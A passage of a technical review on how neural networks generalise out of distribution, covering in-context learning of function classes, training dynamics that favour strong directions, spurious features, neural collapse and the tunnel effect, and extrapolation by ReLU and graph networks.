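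Kwon and colleagues note that they draw all their tasks from one function space, while the other two studies mix different classes, but this does not explain why the results differ. The number of unknowns may matter, since a mixture of three fixed cosines has only three coefficients, whereas sinusoids can have any frequency. But the sum of a linear and a quadratic function in Wang and colleagues' experiment has only about 40 coefficients, and the model still did not seem to add the two functions. Until someone explains when transformers add functions and when they choose one, developers cannot use the theorem for linear attention to predict whether a particular transformer will handle a combination.

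### Whether a task within the span is new

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, which uses the same kind of tilted subspaces, calls the test tasks OOD because they have zero probability in training. Tasks with zero probability can still be easy. If a subspace were tilted by only a thousandth of a degree, it would also have zero probability, but a model trained on the original subspace would make almost no extra error there. Under the convex-hull definition, the tasks between two training subspaces are not extrapolation, since each is the average of two training tasks, one from each subspace.

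Goddard and colleagues treat the whole prompt as the input and classify a change of tasks as a special kind of covariate shift. Enough noise-free examples determine the correct answer, whichever tasks were common in training, so for long prompts the change can be pure covariate shift. With a short prompt, several tasks fit the examples, and the best prediction depends on how common each of them is. A change of tasks then also changes P(Y | X), which adds concept shift.

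*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) separates learning a new task from recovering one that occurred in training. A task between two training subspaces fits neither description well, because it did not occur in training, but a single fixed procedure solves it along with all the training tasks. Wang and colleagues would not count it as a new kind of task. They accept that models can learn new instances of a familiar class, such as linear functions with unfamiliar weights, and deny only that models can learn kinds of input-output relation absent from training. Kwon and colleagues also expect models to fail on functions outside the span, so the two groups mostly disagree here about what to call OOD.

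Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to made-up labels. Language models can learn from a few examples to label positive reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that the model applies a distinction it already knows and then looks up which label similar examples carry in the prompt, so the task is less new than it looks. In their small-scale version of the task, a transformer trained on enough different labels could handle unseen ones, but only while the underlying function stayed linear. When the function became quadratic, the model failed even though the correct labels appeared in the prompt. The lookup resembles what induction heads do, which may be why Song and colleagues' models needed those heads when symbols replaced category names.

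Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model from 2024, a task in which random linear rules assigned words to ten labels. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, but much higher when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs and the model only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 trained on this kind of task solved it, so the rules were learnable. This is good evidence that Llama-3-8B could not learn such rules from a prompt. However, it was a small model even for 2024, and the result does not show that the much larger models of 2026 have the same limit.

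*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines the internal vectors that a transformer forms for its training tasks. It describes a mode in which the model infers an unfamiliar task from statistics of the prompt, such as how often each symbol occurs, instead of combining vectors for known tasks. The paper proves that if the correct predictions for unfamiliar tasks vary in more dimensions than the known task vectors span, the model's representations cannot all stay within that span. A low-dimensional account of how a model handles familiar tasks may therefore not apply to unfamiliar ones.

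Kwon and colleagues attribute the OOD abilities of large language models to the diversity of their training data, which might cover most of the directions that new tasks require. In regression, this claim is precise, because each task is a vector and the span of the training tasks can be calculated. Nobody has identified such directions for tasks like summarising a contract or debugging a program, so the explanation cannot be used to predict which new tasks a language model will fail on.

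## How training selects directions and what it discards

Aaronson and colleagues' guarantee applies to learned rules that use few features or directions, but it does not establish whether ordinary training produces such rules. In some simple networks, gradient descent favours them for at least part of training.

### Strong directions first

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the exact course of training for a linear network with one hidden layer, y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but splitting it in two changes the order in which the network learns. They assume whitened inputs, which have variance 1 in every direction. The correlations between inputs and outputs then separate into modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction. A mode's strength s measures how closely its two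 directions are related in the training data.

Let a be the first layer's weight for a mode and b the second layer's. With small training steps, they change according to

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),
τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so growth is slow while both are near zero. If they start out equal, their product u = ab follows

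τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product grows exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to s, and then levels off at s. Starting from u₀, it gets halfway after about (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀). If u₀ is one millionth, this is 0.8τ for a mode of strength 10, 6.9τ for strength 1 and 58τ for strength 0.1. At time 3τ, the network has fully learned the mode of strength 10, but the mode of strength 1 has reached only 0.04% of its final value. In a single-layer linear network, every mode gets halfway after 0.69τ, regardless of its strength.

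If training stops at 3τ, the network uses essentially one direction. With more time, it learns every mode whose strength is above zero, unless the hidden layer has too few units, in which case it keeps only the strongest modes. A direction with a strength of exactly zero stays close to its tiny starting value, so the network depends on that direction very little, but the guarantee requires no dependence at all.

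This solution also assumes starting weights that keep the modes separate. In simulations, small random starting weights gave similar curves, and so did a nonlinear network, but Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved that linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones learn in steps. It remains open whether deeper networks do so throughout training.

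The size of the starting weights can also determine which rule a network learns when several fit the data perfectly. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes this for networks that multiply each input by a product of separate weights. In a two-layer network of this kind, tiny starting weights lead to the rule whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, and very large ones lead to the rule whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. If the only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and the answer 2, tiny starting weights give the rule x₁, which uses one feature, while very large ones give 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, which uses both.

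The preference also depends on the training algorithm. Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, rescales each update so that all its directions have about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that an idealised version learns all the modes of a deep linear network at the same speed. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that this holds when each update uses the full training set, but that noise from small batches can make the network learn strong modes before weak ones again. A claim that training prefers few directions is therefore incomplete without the algorithm, the batch size and the starting weights.

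### The average gradient outer product

To check which directions a trained network uses, a developer can look at its gradients. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where the average is usually over the training inputs. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀGv is the average squared slope of the output in the direction v. The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions to which the output is most sensitive, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) treats them as the most relevant input features. For a network with several outputs, the definition in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) amounts to adding up their separate matrices.

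For example, the gradient of f = (x₁ + x₂)² is 2(x₁ + x₂) times the vector (1, 1). G then has a positive eigenvalue in the direction (1, 1) and a zero eigenvalue in the direction (1, −1), which correctly shows that f depends on only one direction. In general, if f(x) = g(Wx), every eigenvector of G with a positive eigenvalue lies in the span of the rows of W. PCA on the inputs could not show this, because it measures only how the inputs vary.

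*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) found that in trained networks, if W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW is nearly proportional to the average gradient outer product taken with respect to that layer's input. Each layer thus magnifies the input directions to which the output is sensitive. The paper also adds this form of feature learning to kernel machines, which predict from the similarity between inputs and normally cannot learn features. The method fits a kernel machine, calculates its average gradient outer product, uses that matrix to reweight the input directions and fits again.

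A network can still depend on a direction with a small eigenvalue when inputs are away from the training data. Suppose y is always 0 in training and the network contains a ReLU unit that switches on only when y exceeds 1. The unit's slope is zero at every training point, so G does not reveal this dependence. G does reveal the leftover term 0.5y from the earlier regression example, because that term's slope is 0.5 even where y is 0. G also does not identify which directions the correct rule uses. On Colored MNIST, it would reveal that a network relies on colour, but not that this is a mistake.

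### A bottleneck trained on dynamical systems

Another way to get a rule with few directions is to build the restriction into the network. In July 2026, Hardik Rajpal and Dan Goodman tested this in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. They used six systems of equations, each describing how a point moves through three-dimensional space. They trained on three chaotic systems (Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B) and held out two chaotic ones (Chen and Sprott A) and a periodic one (Lissajous). They used a random rotation to place each path in a ten-dimensional space, with some added noise. The network had to predict the next point.

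The network passed its input through 500 recurrent units with fixed random weights, then through a narrow trained layer (the bottleneck) and a linear output layer. It could fit the training data without the bottleneck, but needed the bottleneck to succeed on new rotations of the training systems and on the held-out systems. With the bottleneck, its error on held-out systems was typically close to its error on new rotations.

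The bottleneck worked best with ten units, which is the dimension of the input, rather than three, the dimension of the systems, although the activity in those ten units was still mostly three-dimensional. This is probably because the output layer is linear, so with k bottleneck units its predictions stay within k dimensions, while the random rotations together fill all ten. Widening the bottleneck beyond ten units increased the error only slightly. The benefit may therefore come less from the layer's narrowness than from training it by backpropagation across many rotations, since the network without a bottleneck has no layer trained this way.

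The transfer may also have succeeded because the network learned a refined version of a simple rule, which is to continue in a straight line from the last two points. On a smooth path with closely spaced points, this rule predicts the next point fairly well in any system and any orientation. A network that learned it would transfer well without having learned anything specific about the three-dimensional systems.

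Rajpal and Goodman also measured "causal emergence", which compares how well a summary of the network predicts its own future with how well the individual units predict it:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ,t; V_{t+1}).

Here I is mutual information, V is the bottleneck's activity along its three main directions, and Yᵢ is the activity of one of the 500 recurrent units. During training, Ψ fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Networks with a more predictable summary had lower errors. Among networks with equally predictable summaries, those whose individual units predicted less had lower errors.

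Ψ therefore describes a change in the representation that the error curve does not show. It is harder to use as a warning sign, because comparing it with error requires first dividing by the predictability of the true three-dimensional system, which a developer would not normally know. The sum also counts information more than once when units share it, so Ψ depends on how much the units duplicate each other. Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

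### When the easy direction is spurious

The strength of a mode measures a correlation in the training data, and it can be higher for a spurious feature than for a reliable one. In the example with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and the answer 2, the rules x₁ and 2x₂ both fit. Suppose 2x₂ is the correct rule and x₁ is spurious. Training from tiny weights still picks x₁, because x₁ has larger values and so needs a smaller weight. If the correlation between x₁ and the answer later reverses, so that x₁ is −2 while x₂ is still 1, the correct answer is still 2 but the network predicts −2.

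Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this effect in larger networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied almost entirely on the digit. Randomising the digits at test time reduced accuracy to about chance, whereas randomising the photographs made almost no difference. Once a network can classify the training images from the digits, its error is so low that little gradient remains for learning about the vehicles. The guarantee for rules with few directions does not cover the randomised digits, because the learned rule uses the digit, whose relation to the vehicle has changed.

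In June 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, asked when a learner can find the reliable directions instead. In their model, the inputs have d dimensions, and a k-dimensional subspace has the same link to the label in every training domain. The remaining directions are spurious, and their link to the label varies between domains by an amount γ. If γ is zero in the main version of their model, no amount of data can identify the reliable subspace. Otherwise, under further assumptions, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

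k(d − k) / (number of domains × γ²).

Halving the variation between domains quadruples the data needed. The domains must also vary in enough different ways to expose every spurious direction. On a version of Colored MNIST, going from no variation to high variation raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM. The variety of the training domains mattered more here than the choice between the two methods.

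Even a one-dimensional reliable subspace can be hard to find. Zhou, Li and colleagues construct cases where exhaustive search needs only a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that succeeded would also solve a problem they assume is computationally hard. They do not derive this assumption from better-known ones, and their result concerns the worst case.

They also point out that the spurious signals in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) are themselves low-dimensional. This makes them relatively easy to remove when they vary strongly between domains, unlike the subtler, higher-dimensional shifts typical of DomainBed. It also means a preference for few directions cannot separate reliable features from spurious ones. On Colored MNIST, this preference selects for colour, the spurious feature, because recognising a digit's shape takes many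 pixels but recognising its colour takes only one direction.

### Neural collapse and the tunnel effect

Classifiers often discard much of the variation within each class as well. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list the four properties of neural collapse, the pattern that earlier researchers found in the last hidden layer late in training:

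1. The representations of each class shrink towards a single point.
2. These points lie equally far from their common centre and as far apart from one another as possible.
3. The output layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class's point.
4. The network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest point.

The average gradient outer product, G, may help to explain why training discards variation within a class. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) studies a model in which each layer applies G to its input and then a random transformation. G shrinks the directions that hardly affect the output, which include much of the variation within a class.

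Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (*The Tunnel Effect*, 2023) found that this compression can begin far from the output. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to each layer. By the seventh layer, a probe reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, reduced the representation to about as many dimensions as there were classes. ResNet-34 needed 20 of its 34 layers to reach 95% of its final accuracy.

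They then trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not been trained on. In most cases, the probe on the last layer before the tunnel was the most accurate, and accuracy fell along the tunnel as the number of dimensions fell. As in Chou and colleagues' work, "OOD" here means testing a newly trained classifier on new classes, not testing the original classifier on shifted images of the old classes.

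### What controls the tunnel

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks under different conditions. For each network, they divided the accuracy of a probe on the last hidden layer by that of the best probe on any layer. A network with no tunnel scores 100%. Averaged over about eight OOD datasets, 39 networks scored below 80%, and only four scored at least 95%.

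| Change | OOD accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips in training | 64% → 78% |
| 100 classes instead of 10 (CIFAR) | 36% → 73% |
| 17 layers instead of 11 | 89% → 69% |
| Shrinking the image later in the network | 65% → 84% |

The number of classes affected the tunnel more than the number of images did. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but the tunnel was weaker on CIFAR-100. More classes also weakened the tunnel when the researchers varied the class count within a fixed set of 10,000 images. This fits the account of neural collapse, because a network that separates 100 classes has to keep more distinctions than one that separates ten.

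They also tested eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. The table shows five of them.

| Network | OOD accuracy retained | Lowest on any dataset | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 82% | 37% | 64% |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 96% | 87% | 71% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 99.7% | 98% | 73% |
| ViT-B, MAE | 98% | 91% | 63% |
| ViT-B, MUGS | 99.5% | 96% | 83% |

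DINO, MAE and MUGS first train networks on unlabelled images. The tunnel was weak or absent in every network except the two versions of ResNet-50. The supervised ResNet-50 kept only 37% of its best accuracy at classifying aircraft models. These networks are small for 2026, with under 100 million parameters, but they show that the strong tunnels seen on CIFAR do not appear in every network trained on more varied data.

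A network that retains more of its accuracy between layers is not necessarily more accurate. The MAE network retained 98% and ResNet-50 only 82%, yet their average OOD accuracy was almost the same. The measure compares a network's layers only with one another, so it does not capture information that a linear probe could not read from any of them.

*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) showed that training with a high softmax temperature can strengthen the tunnel. Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. The scores are first divided by the temperature, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. To make confident predictions, the network must then produce larger scores, which it does largely by aligning the strongest directions of successive layers so that their effects multiply. A few directions come to dominate, much as the strongest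 mode does early in the training of a deep linear network.

The table compares networks with normal and small initial scores. The OOD loss is the percentage by which accuracy is lower at the last layer than at the best layer.

| Network and training data | Rank of the scores: normal → small | OOD loss: normal → small |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 9 → 9 | 10% → 34% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 → 72 | 16% → 51% |
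| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 99 → 27 | 5% → 50% |
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 947 → 128 | 5% → 22% |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks, because one aspect of training changed while the architecture and data stayed the same. But the number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the rank of the scores stayed at nine while the OOD loss more than tripled.

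The same compression can help a network detect unfamiliar inputs. In a VGG network, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan found that layers with stronger collapse were better for OOD detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse for classifying new classes (−0.60). Tight clusters make it easier to notice an input that belongs to none of them, but they retain less information about what the input is. The researchers propose using separate layers for the two tasks. A training penalty keeps the representations in the main network spread out, and an added module after it produces the tight clusters.

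### Lost or underused features

If a classifier fails after a shift, its representation may lack the information it needs, or the output layer may give that information too little weight. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson tested the second possibility in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They took networks that relied on a spurious feature and replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small set of images in which the feature no longer predicted the label. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land, rose from about 75% to 93%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and sex is the spurious feature, it rose from about 47% to 88%.

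A new last layer can only reweight what the representation already contains, so the networks must have represented the birds and the hair well enough, but the original last layer gave those features too little weight. But the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which has many kinds of bird. Their useful features may come from pretraining, so the result does not show that a network trained only on biased data would learn them.

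The tunnel experiments also fit a new last layer, but this often fails to recover information that was available in earlier layers. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which lowered its accuracy on the first five from 92% to 51%. A new classifier placed before the tunnel raised this to 74%, but one placed after it reached only 56%. This result may not hold for other networks. When Harun, Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes, fine-tuning recovered more accuracy with the late layers (51%) than without them (46%).

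A lower probe score does not prove that the information is gone. Masarczyk and colleagues count a direction only if its variance is at least a thousandth of the largest variance. A direction below that threshold still exists, but a probe trained on few examples may not be able to use it. Information can also remain in a form that no linear classifier can read. It is certainly gone only if the network gives the same representation to inputs that need different answers.

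The evidence suggests that a network retains useful information but underuses it when the classes stay the same, the shift breaks a spurious link and the network has had broad earlier training. When a network has trained on a few classes of small images and the new task needs distinctions that those classes did not, the evidence suggests that it loses information, or at least what a linear classifier can read. An earlier layer often still has that information. The large pretrained networks lost little between their best layer and their last, so training a new output layer is a sensible first remedy for them.

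This remedy requires labelled examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold, or examples of the new classes. Without them, a developer cannot tell which features to weight more heavily, so the original classifier makes the same mistakes whether the useful features are missing or present but underused.

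## Predictions beyond the range of the relevant inputs

A network can keep every relevant direction and still be wrong on inputs that lie further along those directions than its training data. Aaronson and colleagues' guarantees exclude this case by requiring the training and test data to overlap in the relevant directions. Kwon and colleagues' span result avoids the problem because their model is linear in the task. Other functions may depend on only a few directions, but that does not determine their values outside the training range.

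### A ReLU network fitted to x²

Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns y = x² from data with x between −1 and 1. The problem has only one input, the fewest possible. Each hidden unit contributes a straight line with one bend, so the network's output is a straight line beyond the last bend. If the output matches the curve's value of 1 and slope of 2 at x = 1, it continues as 2x − 1. At x = 3 the network predicts 5 instead of 9, an error of 4. At x = 10 the error is 81.

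No test on the training data can detect the mistake, because a function that equals x² between −1 and 1 and 2|x| − 1 everywhere else also depends on one input and fits the same data. If that were the true function, the network's predictions would be correct at every distance.

A finite number of bends guarantees only that the output eventually becomes straight, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this tends to happen close to the training data. If an input x = tv moves outward along a fixed direction v as t grows, a unit with weights w and bias b is on when t(w·v) + b is positive. For large t the bias hardly matters, so which units are on depends almost entirely on the direction, and the output grows linearly with t. Xu and colleagues prove this for very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the slope approaches its limit at rate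 1/t. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

Smoother units do not solve the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network on x² between −3 and 3 using GELU units, which are common in language models. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

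### When a straight continuation is correct

If the true function is linear, a ReLU network can learn it everywhere, but it needs more varied data than linear regression does. For example, if y = x and all the training inputs are positive, linear regression recovers this function from two points. A ReLU network could instead learn a function that equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which fits the training data equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that wide two-layer networks converge to the correct linear function if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some coordinates of the training data were always positive or one was constant.

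Graph neural networks can extrapolate on some non-linear problems because their designers build in the non-linear step. Such a network keeps a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it from the node's neighbours. To find shortest paths, the classical Bellman–Ford algorithm repeats the update

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u).

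If the architecture takes the minimum over the neighbours' contributions, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. If the architecture sums them instead, the trained part has to approximate the minimum, and the approximation fails outside the training range. Xu and colleagues found that networks with a built-in minimum handled larger graphs and unfamiliar edge lengths much better.

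The non-linear step can also go into the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network, for each pair of bodies, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. These numbers add no information to the masses and positions, but they leave only a nearly linear function to learn, and errors on unseen masses and distances fell.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove a guarantee for the shortest-path case. They train a network with a built-in minimum operation on a small, specially chosen set of graphs and penalise the number of non-zero weights. If the penalised loss is close enough to its lowest possible value, the network must carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford, which find the shortest paths with at most K edges, almost exactly on a graph of any size. Sparsity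 helps here because the architecture already has the right form for the algorithm, and the algorithm is the sparsest way to fit the chosen graphs.

### Drift towards a constant

Image classifiers often behave differently from the network fitted to x². In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found on eight image and text datasets that predictions tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a network trained on squared error, that is the average target value in the training data. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class in training, so with ten equally common classes the predicted probabilities move towards 10% each.

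Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to low-dimensional structure inside the network. Each layer's weights respond mainly to a limited set of directions, and the representations of training inputs lie largely within them. Representations of unusual inputs lie less within them, so multiplying by the weights produces shorter vectors, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. They also prove, for a simplified deep ReLU network, that inputs outside a very narrow set of directions produce small outputs.

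The drift has exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool a classifier produced longer vectors than ordinary digits and moved the predictions away from the constant. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions drifted towards the constant if the photographs were blurred, but rose if they contained specks of noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. For a dataset of Amazon reviews, they kept only misclassified test examples, which probably exaggerated the drift because models tend to be less confident on these.

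A developer can use this drift by choosing what the network predicts. Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points. If a network is trained to predict these rewards, its predictions on unusual inputs drift towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often. An ordinary classifier under the same scoring almost never abstained.

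Linear growth and drift are compatible because the experiments change the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues make the input numbers larger and larger, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly change what the image shows, and their proof covers only inputs of limited length. Rocha and colleagues also point to normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activity. Normalisation can matter, but Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks without it.

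Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer norm keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded on every input. Without one, some training sets make that output grow without limit. A bounded prediction can still be less accurate than an unbounded one. If a network fitted to x² between −1 and 1 levelled off at 1, its error at x = 3 would be 8, twice the error of a network that continued along the tangent at x = 1.

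### Assumptions that the training range cannot test

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes such failures to flexible models making almost no assumptions about the process that generates the data. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) start from the same difficulty, since the true function could take any values outside the training domain. They therefore consider only functions that satisfy a polynomial differential equation, as the sine function satisfies y″ = −y, and they prefer equations that take fewer bits to write down.

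Dakhmouche and Gorji argue that a model needs building blocks that satisfy different kinds of equation. To test this, they combined sigmoid networks of different depths. The average squared error just outside the training range fell from 1.17 to 0.08 for a sine and from 0.22 to 0.15 for a quadratic, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens out. The theory gives this design limited support, because its main result assumes that every function the model can represent satisfies one fixed linear equation, whereas a neural network's equation changes with its weights. They also prove that sigmoid networks flatten to a constant far from the data, and their combined network is still made of sigmoid units.

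Aguilar and colleagues treat the problem as one of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine how the function continues. Between −π and π, the sine function and a certain polynomial of degree nine differ by at most 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A small sample of noisy measurements cannot reliably distinguish them. If n measurements have noise of standard deviation σ and the two functions have a root mean square difference of ε, a test's chance of picking the right function is at most Φ(√n · ε/2σ) for at least one of the two, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 measurements, that limit is 69%. With 10,000 measurements it is practically 100%, so this pair can be told apart, unlike the functions in the x² example, which agree exactly in the training range.

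Aguilar and colleagues then compared networks with the same architecture but different inputs. Both networks learned the sine between −π and π, with an error of 0.3% on that range. Between π and 3π, the network that received x had an error of 155.9%, while the one that received sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3%, about 520 times lower. One of the second network's inputs was the correct answer, so this ratio is less impressive than it looks, and the other tasks in the table are more informative. The table gives errors outside the training range, as percentages of the average size of the correct answer.

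| Task | Network, raw inputs | Network, suitable features | Linear regression, suitable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 155.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| x², trained from 1 to 2 and tested up to 10 | 85.1% | 83.3% | 3.2% |
| Simulated chemical reaction | 24.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Orbital periods of distant planets | 79.0% | 60.9% | 3.8% |

For the planets, the suitable features are the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass, because Kepler's third law is linear in them. The network received the same logarithms as the regression but still failed on larger orbits, because nothing made it extend the linear relationship that far. Good features were therefore not enough, because the model also had to extrapolate correctly from them.

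Aguilar and colleagues recommend choosing between candidate features by testing them on a strip of data just beyond the training range. In 300 trials with the sine, this always selected the periodic features, while ordinary cross-validation selected them 81% of the time. The method needs some data from outside the training range and can select only from the listed candidates.

Extrapolation can be unstable even with the right family of functions. Suppose the true function is a polynomial of known degree, and a fitted polynomial of the same degree is within 0.01 of it everywhere between −1 and 1. By a classical result on Chebyshev polynomials, the error at x = 3 is at most 0.17 for degree two but can reach about 226,000 for degree ten. *Into the danger zone* (2026) builds on this kind of analysis to study which assumptions allow stable extrapolation in many dimensions, and how far. It also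 notes that trained networks in scientific applications often extrapolate much further than pessimistic guarantees imply.

### Exactness as a criterion

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. Structural equivalence means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process in a way that preserves their relations on every admissible input. For x², a program that multiplies x by itself meets this condition, but a ReLU network fitted to the function does not, however small its error in the training range.

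A model that meets the condition is right on the test inputs by definition, because the admissible inputs include them. The substantive claim is that no other model generalises, and whether that is true depends on what "generalises" means. If high accuracy is enough, the claim is false. In the materials study, ALIGNN used a fitted approximation and made accurate predictions for most elements missing from its training data. Rocha and colleagues answer that the criterion concerns what a model computes, not how it scores. But if only exact agreement counts as generalisation, the claim is nearly the tautology that exact answers require exact computation.

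They acknowledge that the criterion is not a theorem and list results that would refute it. One would be a fitted network that exactly matches a process that is not piecewise linear, under any shift an adversary chooses. A defender of the criterion could reply that such a network must have become structurally equivalent to the process, unless someone had fixed an independent test of equivalence beforehand. Another result, which avoids this problem, would be a demonstration that OOD performance on a process the network cannot represent exactly keeps improving with more data or parameters, without levelling off.

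The criterion is more useful when applied to the parts of a model. According to Rocha and colleagues, an output is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. They tested a model that calculates a point's distance r from the centre exactly and then uses a fitted network to predict 1/r². Its error was 0.049 on familiar points and 0.046 at new angles, but 4.88 at new distances, where an ordinary network's error was 2.42. The success at new angles was certain in advance, because the model ignores the angle. The predicted failure at new distances could have turned out wrong, but it follows from how ReLU networks are already known to extrapolate. The general idea of exactness indicates which component to examine, but predicting what that component will do still requires results such as those of Xu and colleagues.

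### Extrapolation that becomes interpolation

Defenders of low-dimensional explanations can reply that position in the original coordinates is the wrong measure of whether an input is out of range, as Bonnasse-Gahot argued about convex hulls. If the inputs are sin x and cos x, then x = 7 and x = 7 − 2π are the same point, and every test input lies on the circle that the training data cover.

Rocha and colleagues tested models on the function sin(x² + y²), with x² + y² between 1 and 4.84 in training and up to 16 in the test. Because the sine repeats every 2π, 56.3% of the test points have the same answer as some point in the training range. These points were on average farther from the training data than the other test points, so a detector based on distance would reject many points whose answers follow from the training data and the periodicity. A search over formulas found the correct one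 and was accurate on these points to about 16 decimal places, whereas a group of neural networks failed on them. However, the search had the sine among its building blocks, and without the sine it returned a wrong formula.

On real images, the right transformation can be much simpler than a law of nature. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on tissue images from three Camelyon17 hospitals and tested it on images from another. It ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one 75% of the time. This rose to 98% when they converted all the images to a common set of stain colours, which brought the new hospital's colours close to those in training. Standardising each image's colour channels worked equally well, while a fixed random recolouring lowered the figure to 63%.

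Representations that emphasise relations can have a similar effect. If a network subtracts the average from a group of sizes and divides by their spread, the groups 1, 2, 3 and 101, 102, 103 become identical. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, used this kind of normalisation on visual analogies and substantially improved performance outside the training region. The normalisation helps only if the answer doesn't depend on the absolute sizes it removes. Similarly, a network can treat x and x + 2π as the same point when learning sin x, but not when learning x².

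Learned representations do not bring this benefit automatically. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images lie outside the training hull even in a learned space of 64 dimensions. In simulations, *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) predicted almost perfectly beyond the training range after recovering the hidden variables up to an affine transformation. Such a transformation may stretch, rotate or shift the variables but keeps straight lines straight, so a linear trend in the true variables stays linear in the recovered ones. A representation that bends the variables could fit the training data equally well without keeping the trend linear.

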